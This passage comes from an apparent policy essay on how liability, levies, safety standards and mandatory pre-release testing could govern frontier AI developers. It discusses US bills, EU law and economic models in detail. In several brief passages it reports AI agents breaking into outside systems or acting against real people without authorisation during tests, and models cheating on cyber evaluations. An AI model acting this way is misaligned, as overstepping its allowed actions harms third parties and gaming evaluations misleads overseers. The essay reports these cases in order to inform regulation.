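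The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts without instructions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that nobody might be legally responsible when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. Van der Merwe and colleagues had been more hopeful about a similar hypothetical case, in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. They thought the developer might well be liable for negligence. The two views are compatible, because victims get nothing under negligence law if the developer took reasonable care. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

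Most of the proposals in Congress would hold developers to some standard of care. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). This would settle whether AI counts as a product, which is uncertain because American courts have more often than not declined to treat software as one. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing a developer. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). A later Senate draft would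 combine a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill on hacking, the AI Agent Accountability Act, on 1 October 2026. As 葉 describes it, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage. The liability would be criminal as well as civil, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison. The threat of prison is unusual among these proposals because it does not weaken when the harm exceeds the company's assets. An executive whose firm could lose only $100bn in an $800bn disaster might still take more care to stay out of prison. But prosecutors would have to prove that the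 executive was at fault, and the bill does not cover harms other than hacking, such as epidemics.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act) would go further on the civil side. Stanciuc reports that the draft, which Trahan released in October 2026, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. At the September hearing, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

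If an AI agent damaged a business's network, strict liability would help the business, because the developer could probably afford to pay. Strict liability alone would change little for the largest harms, since the firm in the running example leaves out its safeguards even under that rule. The firm would include the safeguards if it also had to carry more than $111bn of insurance, at a premium that depended on them.

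### Europe after the AI Liability Directive

Europe has the opposite gap. The AI Act gives regulators power over the largest models, but the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have covered victims' claims. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) says the debate was revived in October 2026 by incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents reportedly got into outside organisations' systems during tests.

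Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Commission had gained the power to enforce the Act on general-purpose models only on 2 August, and had since asked several developers to explain their safety practices. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, saw gaps in the law that left people and businesses without full protection when companies' experiments went wrong.

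They have a point about compensation, because a fine under the AI Act can punish a developer for breaking its duties but does not pay a company whose systems an agent damaged. That company has to rely on general or national liability law. The missing directive matters less for preventing catastrophes. Easier lawsuits still could not have recovered more than a developer owns, whereas the AI Act requires precautions before anyone has been hurt.

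## Disagreement about risk and the case for mandatory testing

Liability influences a developer only through the damages it expects to pay, and that expectation depends on its own estimate of the risk. A firm that believes its model is safe will therefore respond weakly to liability, however rich it is.

In the running example, a firm that believes every probability is a tenth of society's estimate leaves out the $1bn safeguards even if it could pay any damages, because they seem to save it only $0.72bn. A negligence rule would not change its decision, because taking care would then seem to save the firm its whole expected damages bill of $0.8bn, which is still less than the safeguards cost.

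A court could restore the incentive by awarding about $1,111bn for an $800bn catastrophe, but it could choose that figure only if it knew how optimistic the firm had been. An insurer that judged the risk more cautiously than the firm did would also help.

Experts do disagree this much. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown. This disagreement matters even if developers are not optimistic on average. The firm in the example skips the safeguards if its estimate is below about a seventh of the true figure. If each of five similar firms has an independent 10% chance of underestimating by that much, there is a 41% chance that at least one does.

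### Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles on limited release

The model of Guerreiro and colleagues has two periods, one developer and *N* households. In the first period, the developer can release its product to everyone or try it out on a limited number of users, *μ*. The trial reveals something about the harm with probability

(*μ*/*κ*)^α

where *κ* is the number of users at which learning becomes certain, and α is between 0 and 1. The first few thousand testers therefore add more to the chance of learning than the next few thousand. In the second period, everyone sees the result, and the developer either releases the product or withdraws it. The developer is never more pessimistic than society.

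The first policy they consider is a payment for realised harm, which works like strict liability with unlimited assets. If the developer and society hold the same beliefs, the developer's expected profit equals society's expected gain, so it chooses the right number of testers and makes the right decision about release. If the developer is more optimistic, each user looks more valuable to it than to society by

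(*N* + χ)(*E*ₛ − *E*_d)

where *E*ₛ and *E*_d are the harm per household that society and the developer expect from one more user, and χ is again the developer's own exposure. A developer that expects no harm at all will always release.

The second policy is a charge that officials set beforehand from their own estimate of expected harm, so the developer's optimism about harm to other people no longer lowers its bill. But optimism still affects the trial, because an optimist expects good results, overvalues the chance to see them and tests on too many people. Officials could correct this by charging optimists more if they knew who the optimists were, but every developer would claim to be a pessimist to get the lower rate.

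A simplified example with invented figures shows the size of the problem. Suppose *κ* is a million users and α is one half. Each tester causes $1,000 more expected harm than the product is worth to that tester, and learning the result is worth $1bn to society. One type of developer agrees with that valuation. Another, equally common type values the result at $1.6bn because it is more confident that the product will pass.

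| Rule for the trial | Testers, developer who agrees | Testers, optimist | Average gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy equal to expected harm | 250,000 | 640,000 | $205m |
| Best single levy for both | 133,000 | 341,000 | $237m |
| Limit of 250,000 testers | 250,000 | 250,000 | $250m |

The best single levy leaves each developer with a net cost of about $1,370 per tester, which is too high for one and too low for the other. A legal limit on the number of testers works for both because, without a levy, developers earn money from each tester and bear almost none of the harm, so both test on as many people as the law allows.

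Mandatory testing, the third policy, reaches the first-best. Officials limit the trial to the size they think best, look at the result, and then approve the product or order its withdrawal. They need to estimate the harm, but do not need to know what the developer believes. Prices fail here because officials cannot see beliefs, whereas in Weitzman's comparison the choice between prices and quantities depended on the slopes of two curves.

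Regulators already use similar schemes in other industries. Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 financial regulators have followed Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in running "sandboxes", in which firms try out products on a limited number of customers. They add that American and German agencies do the same for self-driving cars.

### Testing the firm in the running example

Testing can also bring the two sides closer to agreement. Suppose that models like the firm's are either dangerous or harmless. A dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing the $800bn catastrophe without safeguards and a 1% chance with them. Society puts the chance that this model is dangerous at 10%, and the firm puts it at 1%, which gives the overall probabilities used above. A laboratory test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones.

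| Policy | After a clean result | After a flag | Average gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, firm decides | Release without safeguards | Release without safeguards | −$3bn |
| No test, safeguards compulsory | Release with safeguards | Release with safeguards | $3.2bn |
| Test, firm decides under strict liability | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | $3.35bn |
| Test, officials decide | Release without safeguards | No release | $3.53bn |

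The gains do not include the cost of the test. In the first two rows nobody knows the result, so the decision cannot depend on it.

After a clean result, society and the firm still differ by a factor of about eleven on the probability of a catastrophe, but they agree that the safeguards are no longer worth $1bn. After a flag, the firm's estimate rises from 0.1% to 1.5%, which is high enough for it to install the safeguards. Most of the improvement over the first row therefore comes from the test. Approval by officials adds $0.18bn because society's estimate after a flag is 6.7%, too high for the model to be worth releasing even with safeguards.

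The test has to be compulsory because the firm would not pay enough for it. The firm has only $100bn in assets, so it would pay little more than $20m for a test that is worth $325m to society. If its assets were unlimited, it would pay enough, since the test could save it from enormous damages.

The test's value depends heavily on its quality. If it flagged only half of all dangerous models, it would be worth just $20m to society, even with officials making the decisions. A clean result would be too weak as evidence to justify leaving out the safeguards, but the optimistic firm would leave them out anyway if it could choose.

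### How much of the result depends on the model

The conclusion that taxes fail goes further than the mathematics supports. In the second period, the best tax is zero if officials think the product is beneficial and equal to its whole price if they think it is harmful. Every developer then makes the right decision about release, so the tax fails only in setting the size of the trial. In the invented example, the best single levy achieves 95% of the possible gain. Wider disagreement would lower that share, for example to 74% if the optimist valued the result at $4bn.

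Guerreiro and colleagues also show that a more complicated tax does as well as the regulation. This tax takes all the developer's revenue, and somewhat more in the first period, unless the developer chooses exactly the number of users that officials want. It resembles Kaplow and Shavell's point that a mandate is an extreme tax. Officials need the same information to set it as they need to set the limit on testers. The main comparison is therefore between a rule that sets the right number of users and a tax with the same rate for every user.

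Developers in the model choose a price and a number of users but not how much to spend on safeguards. The model therefore leaves out the main advantage of a levy, which is that it rewards precautions officials have not thought of. In the running example, even the optimistic firm installs the safeguards under the ideal levy, because the charge depends on the officials' beliefs and not on the firm's.

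The case for mandatory approval is stronger when firms cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Guerreiro and colleagues examine this case assuming no disagreement about risk and that a developer can never owe more than its revenue in that period. Making developers pay for realised harm then distorts both the trial and the final release. Charging them for expected harm distorts only the trial, while the testing and approval policy still achieves the first-best outcome.

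### Whose estimate counts

Guerreiro and colleagues follow earlier economists in judging welfare by the planner's beliefs. The regulator's estimate is therefore correct by definition, and any developer that disagrees is mistaken. This assumption favors the regulator in a paper about whether regulators should overrule developers.

In the running example, letting the firm leave out the safeguards costs society $6.2bn if society's figures are right, while requiring them wastes only $0.28bn if the firm's figures are right. Officials should therefore require the safeguards unless there is at least a 96% chance that the firm is right.

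The argument for deferring to officials is weaker when they want to block a release altogether. Withholding a model that the test has flagged avoids a loss of $1.33bn if the officials are right, but gives up a gain of $2.77bn if the firm is right, so the officials would have to be at least 68% likely to be right. The flag is evidence for their view, because it is more than twice as likely if they are right about the model as it is if the firm is right. Someone who thought both sides equally credible before the test should therefore give the officials a 70% chance of being right afterwards, which is just enough to justify blocking the release.

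Regulators have biases too. An official may receive more blame for a disaster than for a useful product that never appeared, and so may overestimate the risk. The assumption that developers are never more pessimistic than society is also questionable now that the head of Anthropic wants stricter rules than governments have adopted. But dropping the assumption makes little difference to the release decision, because a worried developer that bears almost none of the harm will still want more users than society does.

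### Why Gans favours liability

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The paper finds that liability does at least as well as a tax, and a tax does at least as well as a ban on using a harmful technology. A ban on researching the technology ranks last, because businesses would keep using the harmful version they already have.

In this model, businesses choose between two designs of a new technology, and each design suits some businesses better than others. Either may turn out to be harmful. Suppose each advance is worth 10 and the possible harm is 15. Design A has advanced twice, so it is worth 20, but everyone knows it is harmful. Design B has advanced once, so it is worth 10, and it has a 40% chance of being harmful. Subtracting the expected harm leaves 5 for A and 4 for B. Each design's share of businesses is proportional to its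 value after any charges.

| Rule | Value of A after charges | Value of B after charges | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 5 | 4 | 56% |
| Ban on known harm | banned | 10 | 0% |
| Tax on known harm | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| Liability, shared beliefs | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Liability, businesses put B's risk at a tenth | 5 | 9.6 | 34% |

The ban and the tax both push businesses towards B, which nobody has yet confirmed to be dangerous. Liability does this less, because a business that picks B expects to pay damages if B turns out to be harmful. This deterrent is still too weak, because damages cannot exceed the 10 that B is worth.

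Liability has this advantage because Gans assumes that officials can tax or ban only a technology they know to be harmful, which may be realistic politically. If they could also tax suspected harm, the tax would produce the best outcome in this example. But liability also depends on businesses sharing society's estimate of the risk. If they think B's risk is only 4%, as in the last row, liability does hardly better than the tax. Gans leaves out this disagreement, which is central to Guerreiro and colleagues' model.

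Research on a harmful technology can be valuable, depending also on the size of the harm. With a harm of 15, A should be abandoned before the second advance but is worth using after it. With a harm of 100, neither advance would be enough to make A worth using, and Gans accepts that such cases strengthen the argument for prohibition. An engineered epidemic is a harm of this second kind.

The two papers also differ in how they assume society learns about harm. Gans assumes that people discover harm by using a technology, and that early use by everyone is worthwhile on average despite the risk. Under these assumptions, a full release is the best test, and a small trial offers no benefit. None of the four instruments he compares is a trial followed by approval, so Gans's ranking does not show that liability is better than the policy Guerreiro and colleagues recommend.

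According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume instead that knowledge about the risk of disaster arrives with time whether or not anyone uses the technology. That makes delay attractive, because waiting yields as much knowledge as use does and harms nobody. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) consider regulators who do not know how firms learn, and find that the most reliable policy is a sandbox whose limit on quantity changes over time.

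### What regulators can learn from testing

A trial on ordinary users works best for harms that happen often, such as fraud or car accidents. If one user in ten million would try to start an epidemic, a trial on 250,000 people would have about a 2.5% chance of including such a person, and the trial might then cause the epidemic it was meant to prevent. To test for rare and extreme misuse, regulators need experts to attempt it in a closed environment. Guerreiro and colleagues mention this kind of testing but do not model it.

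Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, can now test for some dangerous abilities directly. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke in without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. In April, the institute had reported the first success by any model on a much easier simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

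Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore strong evidence about what the model can do but much weaker evidence about the harm its public version would cause.

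The distinction affects the choice of instrument because setting a capability threshold requires only the first kind of evidence, while setting a levy on expected harm requires both.

It also takes fewer test runs to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the model breaks into this network at least 78% of the time. Twelve failures would leave open a success rate of up to 22%. Showing that the rate was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to this network and this way of running the model. The AI Security Institute has found that letting models use more computing power during a test changes their measured capability, so a model that fails a test may pass it when allowed more computing power. It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber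 evaluations, which can make them look better at a task than they are.

Different tests of the same model can give different impressions of its risk. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. A regulator with only these results might have judged GPT-6 Astra less dangerous than a regulator that had seen it break into the institute's network every time. An approval rule therefore has to specify which tests count, and developers will have a reason to argue for those that make their models look less dangerous.

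The institute's record gives mixed support for treating the regulator's estimate as the right one. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute measures progress by how long the tasks that models can complete take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. Over a year, the first rate would multiply task length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute again in December.

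The institute was too slow to recognise danger, which is the opposite of the overcaution that developers complain about. Its errors were in forecasts, and it corrected them by testing. This supports a rule that bases approval on each model's test results instead of a prediction made years before.

The developer and the testers seem to mostly agree about this capability. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level in the company's own safety framework that includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general instruction. Where both sides accept the measurements, any remaining disagreement is about attackers, defences and safeguards. Those alone could account for a tenfold difference in the estimated chance of a catastrophe, and more runs on a simulated network would do little to reduce that difference,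 though tests of the safeguards might do more.

Testing can also do harm. The AI Security Institute disclosed that during one routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its tests. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, each additional tester also adds some expected harm. But the damage from a dangerous agent does not have to grow with the size of the trial, because a single badly isolated run might be enough to cause it.

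The model also assumes that a regulator can withdraw a product after a bad result, but a regulator can't withdraw an AI model that people have downloaded. If a release is irreversible, the best policy in the model is to allow it or forbid it at the start, so laboratory tests have to come before that decision.

Withdrawing one company's model may not remove the capability for long, either. The institute found that leading openly published models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, so blocking a closed model would give defenders a few months unless the rule also covered the open models that followed. Those months could still be valuable if companies used them to repair their networks. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded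 to the December results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

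## Using thresholds, liability and levies together

American drug companies must test a new medicine before selling it, and patients can still sue them if it does harm. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) point out in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that the law treats many dangers this way, including toxic waste, although economists usually discussed rules and lawsuits as alternatives. A government could also make AI developers pass a test before release and leave them liable afterwards. Whether using both is better than using one depends on how well liability works on its own.

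### A lower standard with liability on top

In Shavell's model, a firm subject to both a safety standard and liability takes the care that the standard requires or the care that the threat of a lawsuit makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. A uniform standard used alone is too strict for safe firms because it also has to restrain dangerous ones. If liability already makes the dangerous firms fairly careful, the regulator can lower the standard so that safe firms spend less on unnecessary care.

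The earlier two-firm example shows the gain. An accident would do $100bn of harm at one firm and $1,900bn at the other. Suppose both could pay any damages, but victims sue only 60% of the time.

| Rule | Care, safer firm | Care, dangerous firm | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | $2.30bn | $5.25bn | $4.77bn |
| Standard alone | $4.61bn | $4.61bn | $5.61bn |
| Liability alone | $1.79bn | $4.74bn | $4.93bn |
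| Liability with a standard of $2.30bn | $2.30bn | $4.74bn | $4.85bn |

With liability in place, the best standard falls by half, to the safer firm's ideal level of care, and the dangerous firm already spends more than that. Combining the two saves $0.76bn compared with the standard alone but only $0.08bn compared with liability alone, because liability was already working fairly well.

If the chance of a lawsuit is below about 25%, the dangerous firm takes so little care under liability that the regulator should go back to a standard of $4.61bn. No firm then spends more than the standard, so liability may compensate some victims but does not make anyone more careful. The same is true if each firm has only $100bn, even if a lawsuit is certain.

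In Shavell's example, which has many kinds of firm, the best standard used alone requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. When liability is added, the best standard is still $86.12 if firms have $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued. It falls to $76 if they have $70,000 and a 65% chance, and to $70 if they have $80,000 and a 90% chance. The best combined standard in this example requires more care than is ideal for the safest firm, because raising the standard slightly above that ideal costs the safest firm almost nothing and makes somewhat more dangerous firms take better care.

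Shavell also considers a regulator that has information about the harm that firms lack. If the harm is $10,000 greater than firms expect, the best standard to combine with liability rises from $70 to $81. If it is $10,000 less, the best standard is zero, because firms overestimate the harm and already take enough care. If AI developers underestimate the harm they could cause, that is therefore a reason for a stricter standard, even where liability works.

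A duty to report incidents could help more than a minimum standard of care. If the duty raised the chance of a lawsuit in the two-firm example from 60% to 90%, liability alone would bring the average cost down to $4.78bn. California and New York already require such reports. Stanciuc writes that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October 2026 to report incidents and fix any harm. But a report sent only to officials does not help victims sue unless the officials tell them about it.

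### When higher damages would be enough

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that Shavell's result relies on courts repeating the same mistake. If victims sue only 60% of the time, courts could multiply damages by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Firms with ample assets would then expect to pay for all the harm they do, and the average cost in the example would fall to the first-best $4.77bn without any standard.

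Schmitz proves that when courts scale damages in this way and all firms are equally wealthy, using both instruments is never better than using the better one alone. Regulation alone is best when the firms' wealth is below a certain level, and liability alone is best above it. In the two-firm example, that level is about $468bn if a lawsuit is certain.

Combining the instruments can be worthwhile when some firms are richer than others. Suppose that half the firms of each kind have $100bn, the other half can pay any sum, and a lawsuit is certain.

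| Rule | Average social cost |
|---|---|
| Liability alone | $8.54bn |
| Standard of $4.61bn alone | $5.61bn |
| Liability with a standard of $4.25bn | $5.50bn |
| Standard of $4.61bn for poorer firms, liability for richer ones | $5.19bn |

In the third row, the standard restrains the poorer firms, and liability makes the rich, dangerous ones spend $5.25bn. The result in the last row is better still, but Schmitz warns that a stricter rule for poorer parties might violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

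California's SB 53 does roughly the opposite, since it exempts smaller companies from its more extensive duties even though liability deters them least. Company size hardly matters for the largest catastrophes, because no AI developer is rich enough for liability to work well.

### When nobody knows what a court will require

Under negligence, a developer also has to guess what a court will consider reasonable care. Kolstad and colleagues suppose that a firm chooses its level of care *x* to minimise

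*C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*)*R*(*x*)

where *C* is the cost of care, *A* is the expected harm and *R* is the probability that a court will demand more care than the firm took. Extra care makes an accident less costly or less likely, and it also improves the firm's chance of escaping liability.

A firm that knows roughly what the court will demand tends to spend too much on precautions, because a small safety margin makes it much less likely to lose. A firm with little idea tends to spend too little, because extra care barely improves its chances in court and it may escape liability anyway.

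An accident at a firm between the two in the example would do $1,000bn of harm, and the firm's ideal spending is $4.61bn. If the firm can pay and victims always sue, it spends $4.84bn when it thinks the court's standard is equally likely to be anywhere within $0.5bn of the ideal. It spends $4.28bn when that range is $3bn either way.

Regulators can correct the second firm's spending with a legal minimum of $3.61bn, if no court would accept less. The firm then knows that the court's standard is between $3.61bn and $7.61bn, and it spends $4.61bn, the level of care that society wants. The best minimum is therefore $1bn below that level. For the first firm, any minimum high enough to change its guess about the court's standard would only make it overspend more.

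AI developers are probably more like the second firm, since courts have hardly begun to define careful development. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as their example of a new technology with this problem. Schmitz objects that the regulator in their model could order the ideal level of care, which would make liability unnecessary. That is true in the model, but the model doesn't account for regulators' mistakes. Real regulators may know that some precaution is worthwhile without knowing how much more would be ideal.

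### A limit with a price on either side

Kolstad and colleagues compare Shavell's result to a pollution-control scheme that Roberts and Spence proposed in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (1976). The scheme combines tradable permits with a charge and a smaller subsidy. Firms pay the charge on any pollution beyond what their permits allow and receive the subsidy for permits they don't use. If pollution is unexpectedly expensive to cut, firms can pay the charge instead of meeting the limit. If it is unexpectedly cheap, they can earn the subsidy by cutting pollution below the limit.

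The same idea applies to the earlier example, where an AI developer's marginal cost of caution is $2m higher or lower than expected. The best mandate was 5 units of caution, and the best levy fell by $10m for each additional unit. Suppose the developer now pays a charge for each unit below 5 and receives a reward for each unit above 5.

| Harm curve | Charge per missing unit | Reward per extra unit | Caution if costs are high or low | Average loss, mandate | Average loss, levy | Average loss, combination |
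|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | $10.67m | $9.33m | 4.33 or 5.67 | $0.67m | $0.17m | zero |
| Steep | $11.6m | $8.4m | 4.8 or 5.2 | $0.2m | $3.2m | zero |

The combination is perfect here only because costs can take two values. With many possible costs, two prices would only approximate the harm curve. But a well-designed combination is never worse than either instrument alone, because it can be set to match either one. A prohibitive charge with no reward is a mandate, and an equal charge and reward make a flat levy. Oxera's *Analysis of the Interactions and Combinations of Tax and Permit Trading Instruments* (2003) also concludes that hybrid systems are more efficient when costs are uncertain.

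Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, observe that governments rarely use the innovative pricing schemes economists have proposed. To apply such a scheme to AI, officials would need to measure units of caution, which nobody knows how to do. They would also be selling developers the right to fall short of the required caution, and for a model that can help design a pathogen, the price should be so high that the scheme becomes a mandate.

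A low cap on fines, such as SB 53's $1m per violation, can accidentally create a charge of this kind. Liability combined with a standard works like the reward, since a developer that exceeds the standard expects to pay less in damages.

### Designation as a trigger

Crossing a designation threshold could make a developer strictly liable, require it to buy insurance or subject it to a levy. Ramakrishnan objected that courts would struggle to separate unusually dangerous capabilities from ordinary ones. With a threshold, a legislature or regulator would draw that line in advance, and most developers would not have to worry about strict liability.

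Errors in the threshold would also cost much less if designation brought strict liability instead of a duty to install safeguards. The harmless model in the earlier example has a 0.001% chance of causing $800bn of harm. Requiring $1bn of safeguards for it would waste about $993m. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay only $1m in damages, because it has just $100bn to lose.

Strict liability alone would still not make the firm install safeguards on the dangerous model, because the firm gains $0.1bn by leaving them out. Designation would have to trigger compulsory insurance or a levy as well. For $200bn of cover, a well-informed insurer would charge about $2m for the harmless model. An insurer that could not distinguish it from a dangerous model lacking safeguards would charge $2bn, and a harmless model earning only $600m would not be worth offering. A levy has the same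 problem, although officials would have to assess only the designated models.

Developers would still have a reason to stop just short of the threshold. In the earlier example, the last stretch of training raised a model's earnings from $4.4bn to $5bn. If crossing the threshold brought strict liability, the firm would expect to keep only $4bn of the $5bn, so it would stop at $4.4bn if the law imposed no obligations below the threshold. Ordinary negligence law can remove this advantage. If a court would find the missing safeguards negligent, the firm would expect to keep only $3.5bn from the smaller model after damages, and it would gain nothing by stopping short.

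The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew, might have worked somewhat like this trigger. Sarel argued in *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023) that the directive would in effect have made high-risk systems subject to strict liability and other systems subject to a fault-based rule. Sarel objected that the high-risk category did not match the economic reasons for choosing strict liability. For example, a system may be risky because of how customers use it, and strict liability for the developer would then give those customers little reason to be careful. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois use designation to require reports, frameworks and audits, but not to impose strict liability, an insurance requirement or a levy.

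### A low line for testing

A threshold could also trigger only a cheap test, leaving developers to choose their safeguards knowing they would be liable for harm. An unnecessary $10m test wastes little money, so the threshold can be low enough to cover dangerous models trained with little compute.

The test also makes liability more effective at influencing an optimistic developer. In the previous section, a flag raised such a developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe to 1.5%. At that estimate, the developer installs the safeguards even with only $100bn at stake, because they reduce its expected damages by about $1.4bn. The test is compulsory, so the developer also cannot protect itself in court by choosing not to investigate.

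But a firm with less than about $72bn would ignore the flag. A richer firm would install the safeguards and release the model, even though withholding it would leave society $1.33bn better off. Keeping the most dangerous models off the market therefore requires a power to block release as well as testing.

### Compliance as a defence in court

A law may also protect developers from lawsuits if they have followed the rules. If the protection is complete, developers gain nothing by taking precautions the rules do not require.

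In the two-firm example, combining liability with a standard of $2.30bn gave an average cost of $4.85bn. If meeting the standard protected firms from lawsuits, the dangerous firm would cut its spending from $4.74bn to $2.30bn, and the average cost would rise to $12.30bn. The regulator could raise the standard to $4.61bn, but the average cost would still be $5.61bn, the same as under regulation alone. A low standard is safe only because the threat of a lawsuit makes dangerous firms do more than it requires. A legislature that adopts Shavell's low standard and then adds a compliance defence removes that threat and leaves only the low standard.

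A partial defence does less harm than a full one. If compliance halved the damages, the dangerous firm would spend $4.04bn and the average cost would be $5.34bn, still slightly lower than under regulation alone. If compliance cut damages by more than about 59%, the regulator should abandon the combination and return to the strict standard. Even a defence against punitive damages alone would remove the near-miss awards that Weil wants courts to use against catastrophic risk.

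The best argument for a compliance defence is that, without one, the threat of litigation can keep useful products off the market. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* argues that because courts make errors, firms face unpredictable litigation, which discourages socially valuable activity. The state may then do better to find out beforehand how risky firms are and set safety standards accordingly. Compliance should rule out tort claims entirely in some situations and only reduce the penalties in others.

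Careful release of the earlier model would benefit society by $2.7bn but bring its developer only $0.5bn under a perfectly applied negligence rule, with $0.8bn of expected harm remaining. If the developer can pay damages in full, courts would have to find it negligent, despite its care, more than five times in eight before it withheld the model. A developer that feared an enormous judgment might withhold it at a much lower error rate. A compliance defence would keep the model on the market, and would not reduce safety if the rules required the $1bn of safeguards.

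The argument is much weaker if the rules require only documents. A developer could publish a safety framework for almost nothing, so protecting the developer from lawsuits in return would remove a reason to spend the $1bn. A test result gives officials more information about a model's risk, but the test in the previous section missed one dangerous model in ten, and making a pass a complete defence would protect the developers of those models too.

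The defence would do the most damage for harms of a few billion dollars, which developers can afford to pay. For an $800bn catastrophe, the firm in the running example leaves out the safeguards with or without the defence.

American law has generally treated safety rules as minimums. Shavell notes that meeting them does not normally make a party immune from liability, and Kolstad and colleagues wrote in 1987 that no court accepted compliance with an agency's standard as a complete defence to negligence. Amodei's proposal, under which careless developers would remain liable even if they followed the rules, fits this tradition. Sarel warns, however, that when breaking a regulatory duty exposes a company to liability, the company may take excessive care to make sure it complies.

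### The combinations in American bills

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 combine duties before harm with a change in the rules on lawsuits.

| Proposal | Duties before harm | Effect on lawsuits or state law |
|---|---|---|
| Lummis bill, 2025 | Transparency | Protects developers from civil liability, except for recklessness or wilful misconduct |
| Trump America AI Act, draft of March 2026 | No deployment of advanced AI until the developer meets the requirements of a federal programme | Lets officials and private parties sue over defective or dangerous AI; overrides state AI frameworks |
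| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Risk plans, incident reports and independent audits | Overrides state laws on model development for three years |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal power to block unsafe models | Creates a duty of care; overrides state AI laws |

Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill is the clearest example of a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who meet certain conditions. According to NBC News, her office argued that developers face unlimited legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools. This argument has some merit, because a doctor may be well placed to catch a mistake in an AI system's advice. But the bill would also shield developers who were careless but not reckless from liability, removing much of their reason to prevent the mistakes that doctors miss.

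The Trump America AI Act comes closer to Shavell's combination. According to a summary from Senator Blackburn's office, it would require developers to join a federal programme and allow claims against them for defective design, failure to warn and similar faults. Businesses that substantially modified or intentionally misused a system could also be liable. Barnes & Thornburg adds that the draft would override states' AI frameworks.

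Representative Lori Trahan has helped write two proposals that would form a similar combination. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that she worked on the Great American AI Act with Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that large frontier developers would face civil penalties and court orders if they breached their duties, and that the Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards. Her later CLAIM Act would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. If Congress passed both, audits might uncover dangers that developers had missed, and strict liability would give developers a reason to take precautions that auditors had not thought of.

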